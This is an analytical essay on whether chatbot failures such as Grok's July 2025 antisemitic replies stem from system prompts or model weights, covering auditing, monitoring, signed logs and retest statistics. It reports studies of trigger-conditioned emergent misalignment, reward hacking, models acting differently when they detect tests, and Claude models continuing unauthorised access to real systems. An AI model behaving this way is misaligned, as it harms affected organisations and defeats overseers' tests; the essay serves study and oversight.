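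That inference is still weak. The one false report came from the longest prompt in the experiment, which was about 50 tokens. The leaked Claude prompts described earlier were hundreds of times longer. A developer could also retrain a model to be more flattering without much effect on which calendar tool it selects, so an unchanged choice of tools would not show that the weights are unchanged. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no test of this kind can prove which model a provider is running.

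They also used a simpler check that can detect changes to the configuration. Many APIs report how many tokens the model received. If the auditor's message contains 40 tokens and the provider reports 65, something has added 25. In a scan of 75 services on OpenRouter, 44% departed from the model's official template, and some had added hidden system prompts. This method would work well for finding the lines appended to Grok's prompt, but public replies on X don't include a token count. Even where a count is available, it shows only that someone added text and doesn't rule out a change to the weights on the same day.

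### Watching a product for steering

Outsiders can check much more if they start collecting replies before an incident. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, propose monitoring chatbots for political or religious steering. Their method is to ask the chatbot a small set of open-ended questions at intervals, convert the replies to numerical representations of their meaning, and test whether the average has moved by more than chance would explain.

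Kröger and Barkett tried the method on models whose system prompts they had altered themselves. Some of the altered prompts told the model to believe in a conspiracy theory without mentioning it. With these prompts and questions about politics in general, the method classified at least 98% of comparisons correctly. It also classified all 50 comparisons correctly in a test using Grok 4's published prompt and a version rewritten from a conservative Christian viewpoint. All the altered cases in that test used the same rewritten prompt, so the result covers only one alteration. Kröger and Barkett could not test the prompt behind Grok's "white genocide" replies because xAI had never published it.

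The method relies on the model itself staying the same, as it did in these experiments. In a live product, retraining could change the answers just as much and set off an identical alarm. Harmless edits can set it off too, since in earlier work the same statistical test detected even typing errors in a system prompt.

Repeated testing also causes false alarms. An auditor who tests once a week, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has about a 93% chance of at least one in a year even if nothing changes. A stricter threshold reduces the risk but makes small changes harder to find.

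The grading can also change. Auditors often use another AI model to score replies, and its developer may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of examples that people have already scored and regularly having the grading model rescore them. If its scores for these examples shift, the grader has changed. In all 60 trials with a silent update to the grader, this check detected the change and never attributed it to the product.

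Monitoring is most useful for establishing when a fault occurred. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test sensitive enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. The test needs the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, which only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter returned. An outsider who took frequent measurements on several surfaces could check a developer's account of when the fault occurred and which surfaces it affected, but only the developer could show that those surfaces shared the same weights.

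### Published prompts, signed logs and auditors

Published prompts have already helped outsiders catch a bad change. Fortune (2025) reported that users could view Grok's prompt and so caught the February 2025 instruction that shielded Musk and Trump from critical sources. They needed no statistics because the instruction was plain to read.

Publication works less well when it is incomplete, as it was in July. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that the prompts for some of Grok's personas, including one meant to convince users of conspiracy theories, became public because Grok's website exposed them.

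Outsiders can partly check whether a published prompt is the real one by running it through the API and comparing the replies with the live product's, using the kind of test that Kröger and Barkett adapted. A close match would be quite reassuring, since a large hidden instruction or a different model would probably change the replies to well-chosen questions. A mismatch would be harder to interpret because the live product may also use search results, filters and earlier messages. Developers could make the comparison much more useful by offering an API setting that reproduces the whole public configuration.

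Another weakness is that outsiders usually see a developer's account only after something has gone wrong. A signed change log would address this. At each release, the developer would compute checksums of the weights, the prompts and the surrounding code, sign them with a date, and publish them. The checksums would not reveal the contents of the files. If the developer later claimed that the weights had not changed since June, anyone could check whether the weights' checksums for June and July matched, and the developer could not change earlier entries without being noticed.

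But the log would show only what the developer recorded, and its servers might be running something else. The log would also need to cover the code that assembles the prompt, since a checksum of Grok's main prompt file would have missed the appended lines. Cryptographers have worked on proofs that a particular reply came from a particular model, but a 2022 system cited by Gao and colleagues needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Special hardware could also certify which software and weights it has loaded, but this too requires the developer's cooperation.

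An independent auditor with confidential access could run the most direct checks. The auditor could compare the weights on the servers with the signed checksums, read the full change history, and replay the faulty conversations, changing one component at a time. In the Grok case, an auditor could have rerun xAI's ablations, counted the failures, and found out whether the model had changed between 7 and 12 July.

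Such an auditor would still depend on the developer to have kept all the records and handed them over, and the public would have to trust the auditor's conclusion without seeing most of the evidence. A signed log would reduce that dependence because the developer would have committed to the files before anyone knew there would be an incident. An audit combined with a signed log would be stronger than either alone, and could establish whether the developer had changed the weights, which outsiders can't establish by questioning the chatbot.

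## Whether a fault triggered by a prompt also counts against the weights

If an independent auditor had inspected xAI's servers in July 2025 and confirmed that nobody had changed Grok's weights that week, xAI's explanation would have been much stronger. But the audit would not have answered critics who doubted that a few lines of text could make a well-trained model praise Hitler. If the same lines would have done little harm to another company's model, then Grok's weights were also part of the cause.

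### The dispute over Grok

xAI allowed for no such possibility. It called the cause "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who had already called it credulous to blame the prompt, because "other models can't be pushed into racism, Nazism, and ideating rape" by a small change to a system prompt. Willison added that even if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, the fact that it could suggested a looser approach to safety at xAI than at other developers. If xAI's ablations were sound, they resolve Bicking's doubt about the diagnosis but not Willison's concern about the model.

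Mowshowitz was "very confident" that the published line about politically incorrect claims would not have had a similar effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and he considered fine-tuning the default explanation. He also quoted Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, who said it is hard to prompt a model out of its ingrained worldview and "taboos". By that reasoning, if a short prompt could remove Grok's taboo against praising Hitler, training had not ingrained that taboo very deeply.

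Solomon Messing of New York University, who told Engadget that a change in training was more likely, said he would normally prevent hateful replies through training, or at least run a detector over the output. The reporter who interviewed him thought a combination of factors, including the training data, was more likely than a single trigger such as a faulty prompt. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, suspected that users were already talking to a new model. Click2Houston (2025) quotes her as saying that the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4 and that a fix would probably require retraining. Until then, she said, xAI could only apply "Band-Aids" such as filters and changes to the prompt. xAI never reported any retraining or named the model that was running on 8 July, so it is still unclear whether she was right.

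These critics all commented before xAI published its explanation. Bicking and Mowshowitz judged lines in the published prompt, but xAI later blamed other text that they had not seen. None of the critics reported testing the prompt on another model.

xAI could reasonably reply that any model that follows instructions can be steered, and that customers want this. A novelist may need a convincing bigot, and a company may want a chatbot that jokes with its users. The operator chose the instructions, and a model that ignored them would be defective in a different way. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, made a related distinction in The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025). He thought the bigger question was whether Grok's rants came from many users prodding it or from standing instructions that were flawed all along.

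This reply is more persuasive about responsibility than about cause. xAI trained the model and wrote the prompt, so it was responsible either way. But the repair depends on the cause, because xAI also sells API access to its models, and those customers write their own system prompts. If the weights contributed, a customer who asks for a lively chatbot that matches its users' tone could run into the same fault, even after xAI deleted the instructions from its own prompt.

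### Two models under two prompts

An example with invented figures shows how both sides can be right. Testers run two models, each under an old system prompt and a new one, and measure the share of harmful replies.

| | Old prompt | New prompt | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 8.0% | 7.9 points |
| Model B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| Difference between the models | 0 points | 7.8 points | 7.8 points |

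When the testers keep model A's weights and change only the prompt, harmful replies rise by 7.9 points, so the prompt caused the incident. When they keep the new prompt and replace model A with model B, harmful replies fall by 7.8 points, so model A's weights allowed it. Both are true because 7.8 of the 7.9 points appear only when the new prompt is used with model A's weights, which statisticians call an interaction.

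It therefore makes no sense to ask what percentage of the fault belonged to the prompt. Restoring the old prompt would remove 7.9 of the 8 points, and replacing the weights would remove 7.8, which add up to almost twice the total.

xAI's ablations varied the prompt but used only Grok's own model, which corresponds to the row for model A in the example. xAI couldn't tell from that row alone whether another model would have failed just as badly. To show that the fault was independent of the model in the strong sense, it would have had to run the same prompt lines on other weights and find a similar effect. It could have started with its own older models.

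Anthropic came closer to this with Claude Code's length limits, because it tested them on two models and found the same loss in both. But the two models may share a weakness, so a model from another developer would have been a better comparison.

In the example, restoring the old prompt makes model A exactly as safe as it was before the incident. Model A is still less robust than model B, but tests under the old prompt would show no difference between them. Model A's sensitivity to its prompt may never cause trouble in a product whose prompt stays fixed. But developers revise their system prompts often, and each revision could bring out the same behaviour again.

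### xAI's lines in a different model

Nobody appears to have published a reproduction of the Grok episode using Grok itself. A faithful one would need the model version that ran on 8 July, the full text the software assembled, and the threads Grok was replying to.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest experiment. It studies *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour misbehaves much more widely. In the original experiments, published in 2025, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. During the Grok episode, Mowshowitz quoted a joke that xAI "must have trained the new Grok on insecure code". Nine months later, Dubiński and colleagues gave two of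 the three lines that xAI had blamed, word for word, to a model with that kind of training.

They compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

- the original model;
- a model fine-tuned on secure code;
- a model fine-tuned on insecure code, where every training example began with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant".

That system prompt was an *inoculation prompt*. It is meant to explain the bad examples to the model during training, so that the model learns to behave badly only when told to. The developer leaves the prompt out when the model goes into use. The technique reduced misaligned answers when the researchers tested the model without a system prompt.

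The researchers then added other system prompts. With each prompt, they asked eight separately trained copies of the insecure-code model the same eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. This produced 6,400 answers per system prompt. They discarded incoherent answers and answers containing code, and other AI models graded the rest.

With xAI's two lines as the system prompt, only the insecure-code model became misaligned, at rates the researchers call "especially high"; the original and secure-code models did not. Misaligned answers reached 31% in this part of the study. Some apparently harmless prompts also triggered them, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

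This is a real version of the two-by-two comparison, and it partly supports the critics. The two lines did no visible harm to another company's model, as Mowshowitz had predicted for a similar line, but the same text was harmful when the weights already held a disposition it could trigger.

The test does not show that Grok's weights had such a fault. No one has produced evidence that xAI trained Grok on insecure code, and other training might have had a similar effect or none. The test also left out most of what Grok received on 8 July, including the instruction to be engaging and the other eight appended lines. More importantly, it included no threads. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post can have little effect when the post is a neutral question about making money, and it might have affected the original GPT-4.1 quite differently in a conversation full of hateful posts. Giving the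 real threads, with all eleven lines, to models from several developers would settle Bicking's objection.

### Dispositions that appear only under certain prompts

Dubiński and colleagues created several other models that behaved well until the input resembled their bad training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers with and without the trigger. For the models in the second and third rows, 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary, helpful chat.

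| Model and training | Trigger | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | A question about a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, mostly insecure code | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, mostly insecure code | The same | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A request framed as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |
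| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 examples of good chat | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The researchers' explanation is that training can either shift a model's behaviour everywhere or teach it to behave differently when certain cues are present. Adding good examples removes most of the general shift but may leave some of the behaviour tied to cues. Once the cue appears, the misbehaviour is broad. When asked for a Python string, a model trained on bad code writes bad code and also gives harmful answers about unrelated subjects.

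The last row shows that further training can help a great deal, since a rate of 0.41% is far below 25%. But a clean result under an ordinary prompt is weak evidence about the weights, because the trigger in that row comes from the system prompt, which a developer might edit for reasons unrelated to safety.

The starting weights also affected the results. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on the same examples that produced the 7.1% rate in GPT-4.1, it gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time under the same trigger. Even models with the same starting weights and training data could differ. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Every training example carried the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

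They trained ten copies that differed only in the random seed used in training, and set aside one in which the inoculation had failed. They asked the models for their name, using the answer format from the Hitler examples. Without a system prompt, most copies never or almost never answered "Hitler". With the inoculation prompt, nearly all the answers were "Hitler". With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never gave that name, while others gave it in up to 90% of their answers. All the copies had the same prompt, training data and procedure, so the difference must lie in the weights.

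One trigger was an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character, the opposite of the training prompt. A developer who saw that failure could not plausibly claim the model was just following instructions.

How far these results apply to commercial models is uncertain. The experiments used small amounts of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, while developers also use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Some features of commercial training seem to reduce the problem. When GPT-4.1 learned from wrong trivia answers it had generated itself, prompts similar to the inoculation prompt no longer triggered misalignment. The exact prompt still triggered it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples reduced the misalignment rate from 6.3%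 to 3.1%.

Dubiński and colleagues also cite research from a more realistic setting, in which Anthropic researchers trained models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-style prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. The same researchers found that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. A developer that uses this technique has a particular reason to test the model on prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt.

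People can't reliably tell from reading a prompt whether it will act as a trigger. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the model's internal activity just before it replies under different prompts. The closer that activity was to the activity under the inoculation prompt, the more strongly the prompt tended to bring back the suppressed behaviour. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity between the prompts' text did. A developer can use the method because it has the weights and knows what it used in training, but outsiders testing a closed product cannot.

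### The same prompt in models from several developers

Bicking's claim was about different companies' models, and several studies compare how such models react to the same change in input. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models with 50 descriptions of demographic groups. They told each model who its user was, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and asked it to write 200 words about each group.

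A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group, the researchers subtracted the lowest score for any audience from the highest, then averaged these ranges across all groups. A large average means the model described people very differently depending on who was supposedly reading. The table shows how much larger this average was when the information came from the system prompt.

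| Model | Increase with the system prompt |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.003 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.062 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |

When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who claim to be moderate but really protect economic inequality. It described them neutrally when the user gave the same identity in a message.

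The study's title attributes the effect to position, but the wording also differed. Only the system prompt told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", so the figures may not measure the effect of position alone. This matters less when comparing models, because all six received the same two versions. The same change had almost no effect on one model and a large effect on another. Hidden prompts added by the companies, which the researchers could not inspect, could explain some of that difference, but the weights are the more obvious explanation.

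A model may respond strongly to a system prompt because it follows instructions well, so a strong response is not in itself proof of poor safety. It becomes a safety problem only when the model also follows instructions it should resist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed the most of the models ranked, yet Anthropic's Claude scored best of six models at countering antisemitic and extremist content in tests by the Anti-Defamation League later in 2025. JNS reports that the tests comprised more than 25,000 chats, and Tom's Guide gives Claude's score as 80. The league probably tested a newer Claude, so the comparison is loose.

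Grok came last in the league's tests. It was particularly weak at keeping track of context over several turns, which is relevant to a chatbot that answers in threads, and at analysing images and documents with harmful content. But these tests took place after xAI had repaired Grok, and they used questions from users rather than one fixed system prompt, so they can't show how the other five models would have behaved under the July prompt.

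CNN ran a more direct but very small comparison. A correspondent asked Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT whether people should be careful around Jews, and none gave a hateful answer. When she then asked them to answer in "an edgy, white nationalist tone", Gemini and ChatGPT refused and Grok complied, according to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment*. This fits the idea that Grok was unusually willing to match a hateful tone. But a user asked for that tone outright, and a single exchange with each product is anecdotal. The companies' own prompts and filters could also explain the two refusals, without any difference in the weights.

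Tests on openly available models avoid most of that problem, because researchers can control more of the software around the weights. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) put the same 300 requests to several models in a baseline form and in six altered forms. One altered form lowered Gemma 2 9B's rate of harmful compliance from 12% to 0.33% and raised Mistral 7B's from 91% to 98.67%. Both changes were statistically significant. Llama 3.1 8B's rate hardly changed, since it complied with less than 1% of the requests in their baseline form.

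The content of earlier replies can also affect some models more than others. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) tested four models on harmful requests after showing them examples of an assistant answering other requests, some harmful and some harmless. As the share of harmful examples increased, three of the models generally complied more often, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B barely changed. A thread that already contains Grok's own hateful replies resembles such a set of examples, so a model like GPT-OSS-20B might have resisted the escalation that xAI described. However, this is an inference from a different kind of test, and none of these studies gave the same harmful system prompt to models from several developers.

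### What the prompt asked for

The comparisons don't settle how much a model's misbehaviour under a prompt should count against its weights. That takes judgement, and a reasonable test is how closely the behaviour matches what the prompt asked for. A model that acts maliciously after the developer tells it to be "a malicious, evil assistant" may only be following instructions, although a developer might want it to refuse some of them. If it acts maliciously after being told to be truthful, the prompt explains very little of the behaviour, so most of it must come from the weights.

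The lines that xAI blamed fall between these cases. An instruction to match the tone of a thread full of hateful posts is fairly close to an instruction to write hateful posts, so the prompt explains much of the hateful output. But none of the lines instructed the model to give advice on breaking into a man's home and assaulting him.

xAI's own explanation also assumes that the model should have held out, since it faulted the lines for making Grok ignore its "core values". Those values had to come from somewhere, presumably from training, from the rest of the prompt, or from both. Musk's remark that Grok was "too compliant" and "too eager to please" likewise describes a tendency of the model, or of the model as configured, that existed alongside the faulty lines.

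Most likely, the appended lines triggered the behaviour and Grok's weights made it easier to trigger than it should have been. xAI's ablations support the claim about the lines, though the missing data could change that. The evidence for the claim about the weights is the character of the replies, a test on GPT-4.1 that left out the threads, and experts' general experience. This claim is plausible but unproven, and xAI could still test it by running the lines on other models.

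### A misconfiguration and the conduct that followed

Anthropic faced a similar question in 2026, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security exercises, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach those systems, but how they responded to signs that the targets were real is a separate finding. One model recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on, another reasoned its way back to believing in the simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautioned that this was not a controlled comparison. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but a month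 later it also identified two alignment issues, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026. Its own tests of unreleased models resumed after a brief pause, while external tests were paused for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed external testing with new safeguards, according to Reuters. Most reinforcement learning had also restarted, but Anthropic's *Improving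 our alignment and security efforts* states that some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them or the company could deploy an updated monitoring system.

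## What a behavioural retest can and cannot show

How much a behavioural retest proves depends first on whether the repair was a rollback or a forward fix, because earlier results for the same combination of weights and configuration are available only after a rollback.

### After an exact rollback

The case for relying on behaviour is strongest after an exact rollback. The weights and configuration together determine the probability of each reply to a given input, so if both are identical to what ran before the incident, the probabilities are too. The old test results and the record in use therefore describe the restored product as well as they described the original. A product that sent a million replies a day for a month before the fault has a record of 30 million replies, far more than any retest could add.

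The developer's main task is then to show that the restored state is identical. Checksums of the weights, prompt files, filters, serving code and settings do this better than test conversations, provided the developer also compares the exact tokens that reach the model. A few test inputs are still useful as a final check. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing applications built on language models, recommends pinning the model version and keeping "canary" cases, whose characteristic replies change if the underlying system has changed.

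A company that builds on another developer's model can't inspect every layer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected a silent change to the infrastructure, but this was one function in a small manual study, and random sampling might also explain the failure. The result is still a good reason to check the restored state instead of assuming it is correct.

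Even after a perfect rollback, the product's old record is an incomplete guide to how it will behave. The record contains only the failures that somebody noticed, and some of Grok's objectionable replies seem to have preceded the update that xAI blamed. The inputs may also have changed, so the old failure rate may no longer apply. After a public failure, more people try to provoke the product, and a chatbot with a search tool reads new web pages.

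### Why a forward fix needs new evidence

After a forward fix, a developer has to argue that earlier results still apply. A developer that corrects a routing rule can make a strong argument that they apply to every request that reaches the right server, and it can count the requests that go elsewhere. The argument is much weaker for a rewritten system prompt, because the model processes the whole prompt before every reply.

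*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, treats a prompt change like a code change that needs its own evaluation run, even if the model stays the same. If both change, it recommends testing the new model with the old prompts before changing the prompts. Outsiders could learn little from Google's return to service with Imagen 3 because Google published no such separate tests.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) measured how two real prompt changes affected a coding agent whose weights stayed the same. The agent tries to fix reported bugs in open-source Python projects. The researchers ran it on a standard set of 500 bugs before and after each change, and sorted the bugs into small groups on which it behaved similarly.

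| Change to the prompt | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rules and a new command for submitting finished work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Tool calls in place of commands written as text | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The agent fixed fewer bugs under the seemingly routine new submission rules, and more than half the groups got worse. The switch to tool calls was a large improvement overall, but a fifth of the groups still got worse, which a developer who checked only the total would have missed.

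The counts of groups probably overstate the damage. A group counted as worse if its failure rate rose at all, and many groups contained only five bugs. The researchers had also formed the groups so that the old version fixed nearly all or nearly none of the bugs in each. A group with nearly all its bugs fixed has almost no room to improve, so any random variation between runs would make it look worse. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which reduces this variation but may not remove it.

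CASPER is a method for choosing which old cases to examine first after a change. It runs one to four cases from each group on the new version. A program trained on the agent's logs then predicts which groups the agent now handles worse, using signals such as how the agent moved between reading, editing and testing code. Its ranking scored up to 49% better than a random order at finding those groups early. The smallest gain was about 8%, when the model was changed and one case was run per group.

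Muse and colleagues tested the ranking method only on coding agents and compared it only with random ranking. It would help a team that changes its prompt every day, but it matters less to a developer whose product is offline, who can usually rerun the whole test suite. Ranking old cases also can't reveal a kind of failure that the suite doesn't contain.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a repaired product fails on a share *p* of requests, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials, testers can reject any failure rate that would have made such a run very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the highest rate they cannot reject satisfies:

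(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and therefore:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

According to the *rule of three*, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show at that confidence level that a product fails no more than once in 10,000 replies, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A product that sends a million replies a day could still fail up to 100 times a day at that rate.

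| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero, but a small test is poor evidence of that. If a product fails once in 10,000 replies, a test of 1,000 replies will miss the fault about 90% of the time. xAI did not say how many threads it simulated before it restored Grok, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound from its test.

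The rule also assumes that testers chose *n* in advance, tried one repair and recognised every failure. Each assumption affects the result:

- A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials to support a bound of 1 in 10,000, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7.
- If a team tries 20 repairs that all fail once in 10,000 replies, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass 30,000 trials by luck.
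- If the graders catch only 80% of failures, 30,000 trials without a reported failure support a bound of only 1 in 8,000.

Developers may also want to check the results as they arrive and stop testing when the results seem good enough. Ordinary bounds don't allow for this, because each extra check is another chance to be misled. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the probability that the next session will reveal a type of failure testers have not yet seen. This bound remains valid however often the developer checks the results.

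Li and colleagues base their method on an estimate also used to predict undiscovered animal species. If many species have appeared only once in a sample, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all. Suppose that 2,000 test sessions reveal 12 types of failure, four of them only once. The classic estimate of the chance that the next session reveals a new type is 4 ÷ 2,000, or 0.2%. They replace this estimate with an upper bound, and testing stops when the bound falls below a threshold the developer has chosen.

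Their bound was tighter on records of real coding-agent sessions than one based on the classic estimate corrected for repeated checks. The basic version assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of what the product will face in use, although an extension allows for known differences between the two. The method also assumes that the system stays the same during the test, so, strictly, a developer that edits the prompt after every failure should start counting again each time.

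### When the test inputs resemble each other

A retest built from incident conversations can easily violate the assumption that trials are independent. If testers replay 300 threads 100 times each, they get 30,000 replies, but replies to the same thread may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, each thread either always triggers the fault or never does, so the test has only 300 independent trials and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.01%. A million replies a day to threads like these could then include 10,000 failures rather than 100.

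Most cases lie between these extremes. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per thread and ρ measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 to 1. With 100 trials per thread and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The 30,000 trials are then equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 0.11%.

The effect can be large in ordinary evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed Anthropic models' results on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in the average score) 3.05 times as large. Because precision depends on the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On another reading test, the standard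 error rose by 10%, so testers can't apply the same correction to every test.

Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles related inputs by repeatedly resampling whole groups of them instead of individual answers. This doesn't work when a retest finds no failures, because every resample also contains none and the calculated uncertainty is zero. Miller's formula also gives zero in that case. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, and that the usual correction for related questions can also fail.

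Testers therefore have to estimate ρ from something other than the clean run. They could run the faulty configuration on the same threads and see whether failures cluster. If they can't do that, the safest choice is to count threads instead of replies. More repeats are easy to run but soon stop being useful. In an example Miller works through, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, a limit that doesn't apply to adding new conversations.

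A further problem is that a chatbot's partial failures remain visible in later turns of a thread and may make the next failure more likely. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar problem in tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task. The agent must pass several milestones in order, and testers start it from a prepared state before each one. The paper's example has four milestones, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each.

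This clean record is stronger evidence if the agent loses its progress after each failed attempt in real use. Testers can then be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. The study did not cover chat threads, but a hostile user who can build on the chatbot's last concession resembles an agent that keeps its progress. Testing each turn separately would then make a product look safer than it is.

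### Claims that no prompt can test

Running more trials doesn't help if no reply could contradict the claim being tested. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) looked for testable claims in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on three subjects: self-harm and mental health, violence and other harmful content, and bias. It found 56 safety claims, 29 of which could be tested by prompting.

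Of the other 27 claims, 18 concerned internal behaviour or evaluation processes that a user can't observe. Six described a component or configuration in isolation, and no prompt could objectively settle the remaining three. A developer's statement that only the prompt was at fault resembles the claims about isolated components. A retest can show that the repaired product no longer fails on certain inputs, but not which component had caused the failures.

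Even when claims are testable, a given set of requests may not test them all. Moshood and colleagues compared the 29 claims with 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, and found that the requests tested only 17 of the claims. A request on the same broad subject as a claim did not necessarily test it. For example, a request about violence may have nothing to do with a particular claim about violence.

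Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 original requests, and GPT-5.5 refused 93. A program then produced 1,836 variants of the requests by replacing words, adding or removing adjectives, paraphrasing, or naming a different ethnic or religious group. In one case, Claude refused to list slurs against Black people but listed slurs against Asian Americans when the request was reworded, and it did so again in four further runs.

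Human reviewers confirmed 19 such failures, about 0.6% of the variants of requests the model had refused. These failures still contradicted six of the nine claims that the researchers could test by looking for refusals. A model can therefore score well on a fixed suite even when similar requests would contradict most of the claims behind it.

The study also shows that automated grading can produce many false alarms. Of the 312 replies that three AI judges flagged as failures by majority vote, only 6% were real failures. In many of the other cases the rewording had removed the harmful intent, and in the rest the model had not really complied. A developer who trusted the judges might have kept a product offline mostly because of false alarms. Missing a real failure may be worse, but the study doesn't show how often the judges did this because people reviewed only the flagged replies.

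The study used no system prompt, so its results concern the models more than any product built on them. It described claims without a confirmed failure as "no counterexample observed" rather than verified. The same wording would suit a developer's report on a clean retest.

### Wording that signals a test

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks written either like an exam, with a marking scheme and requests to show its work, or like an ordinary request for only the answer.

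The exam style made the model's written reasoning longer, by hundreds to more than a thousand characters, and the model less often obeyed instructions to give only the answer. Accuracy improved little or inconsistently. In a separate comparison, praise for caution reduced confident mistakes, while praise for competence produced shorter but riskier answers. These results show that a retest can measure the effect of its own wording. They don't show that models hide harmful behaviour during tests, because they were mostly changes of style in one fairly small model.

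Evidence about safety is more worrying but less consistent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the research and calls the evidence on behavioural effects mixed. In some experiments it cites, reasoning about being evaluated caused models to take fewer covert actions, so part of the apparent benefit of safety training may have come from the models recognising the test. In another study it cites, models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested. Checking a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test may therefore miss the effect.

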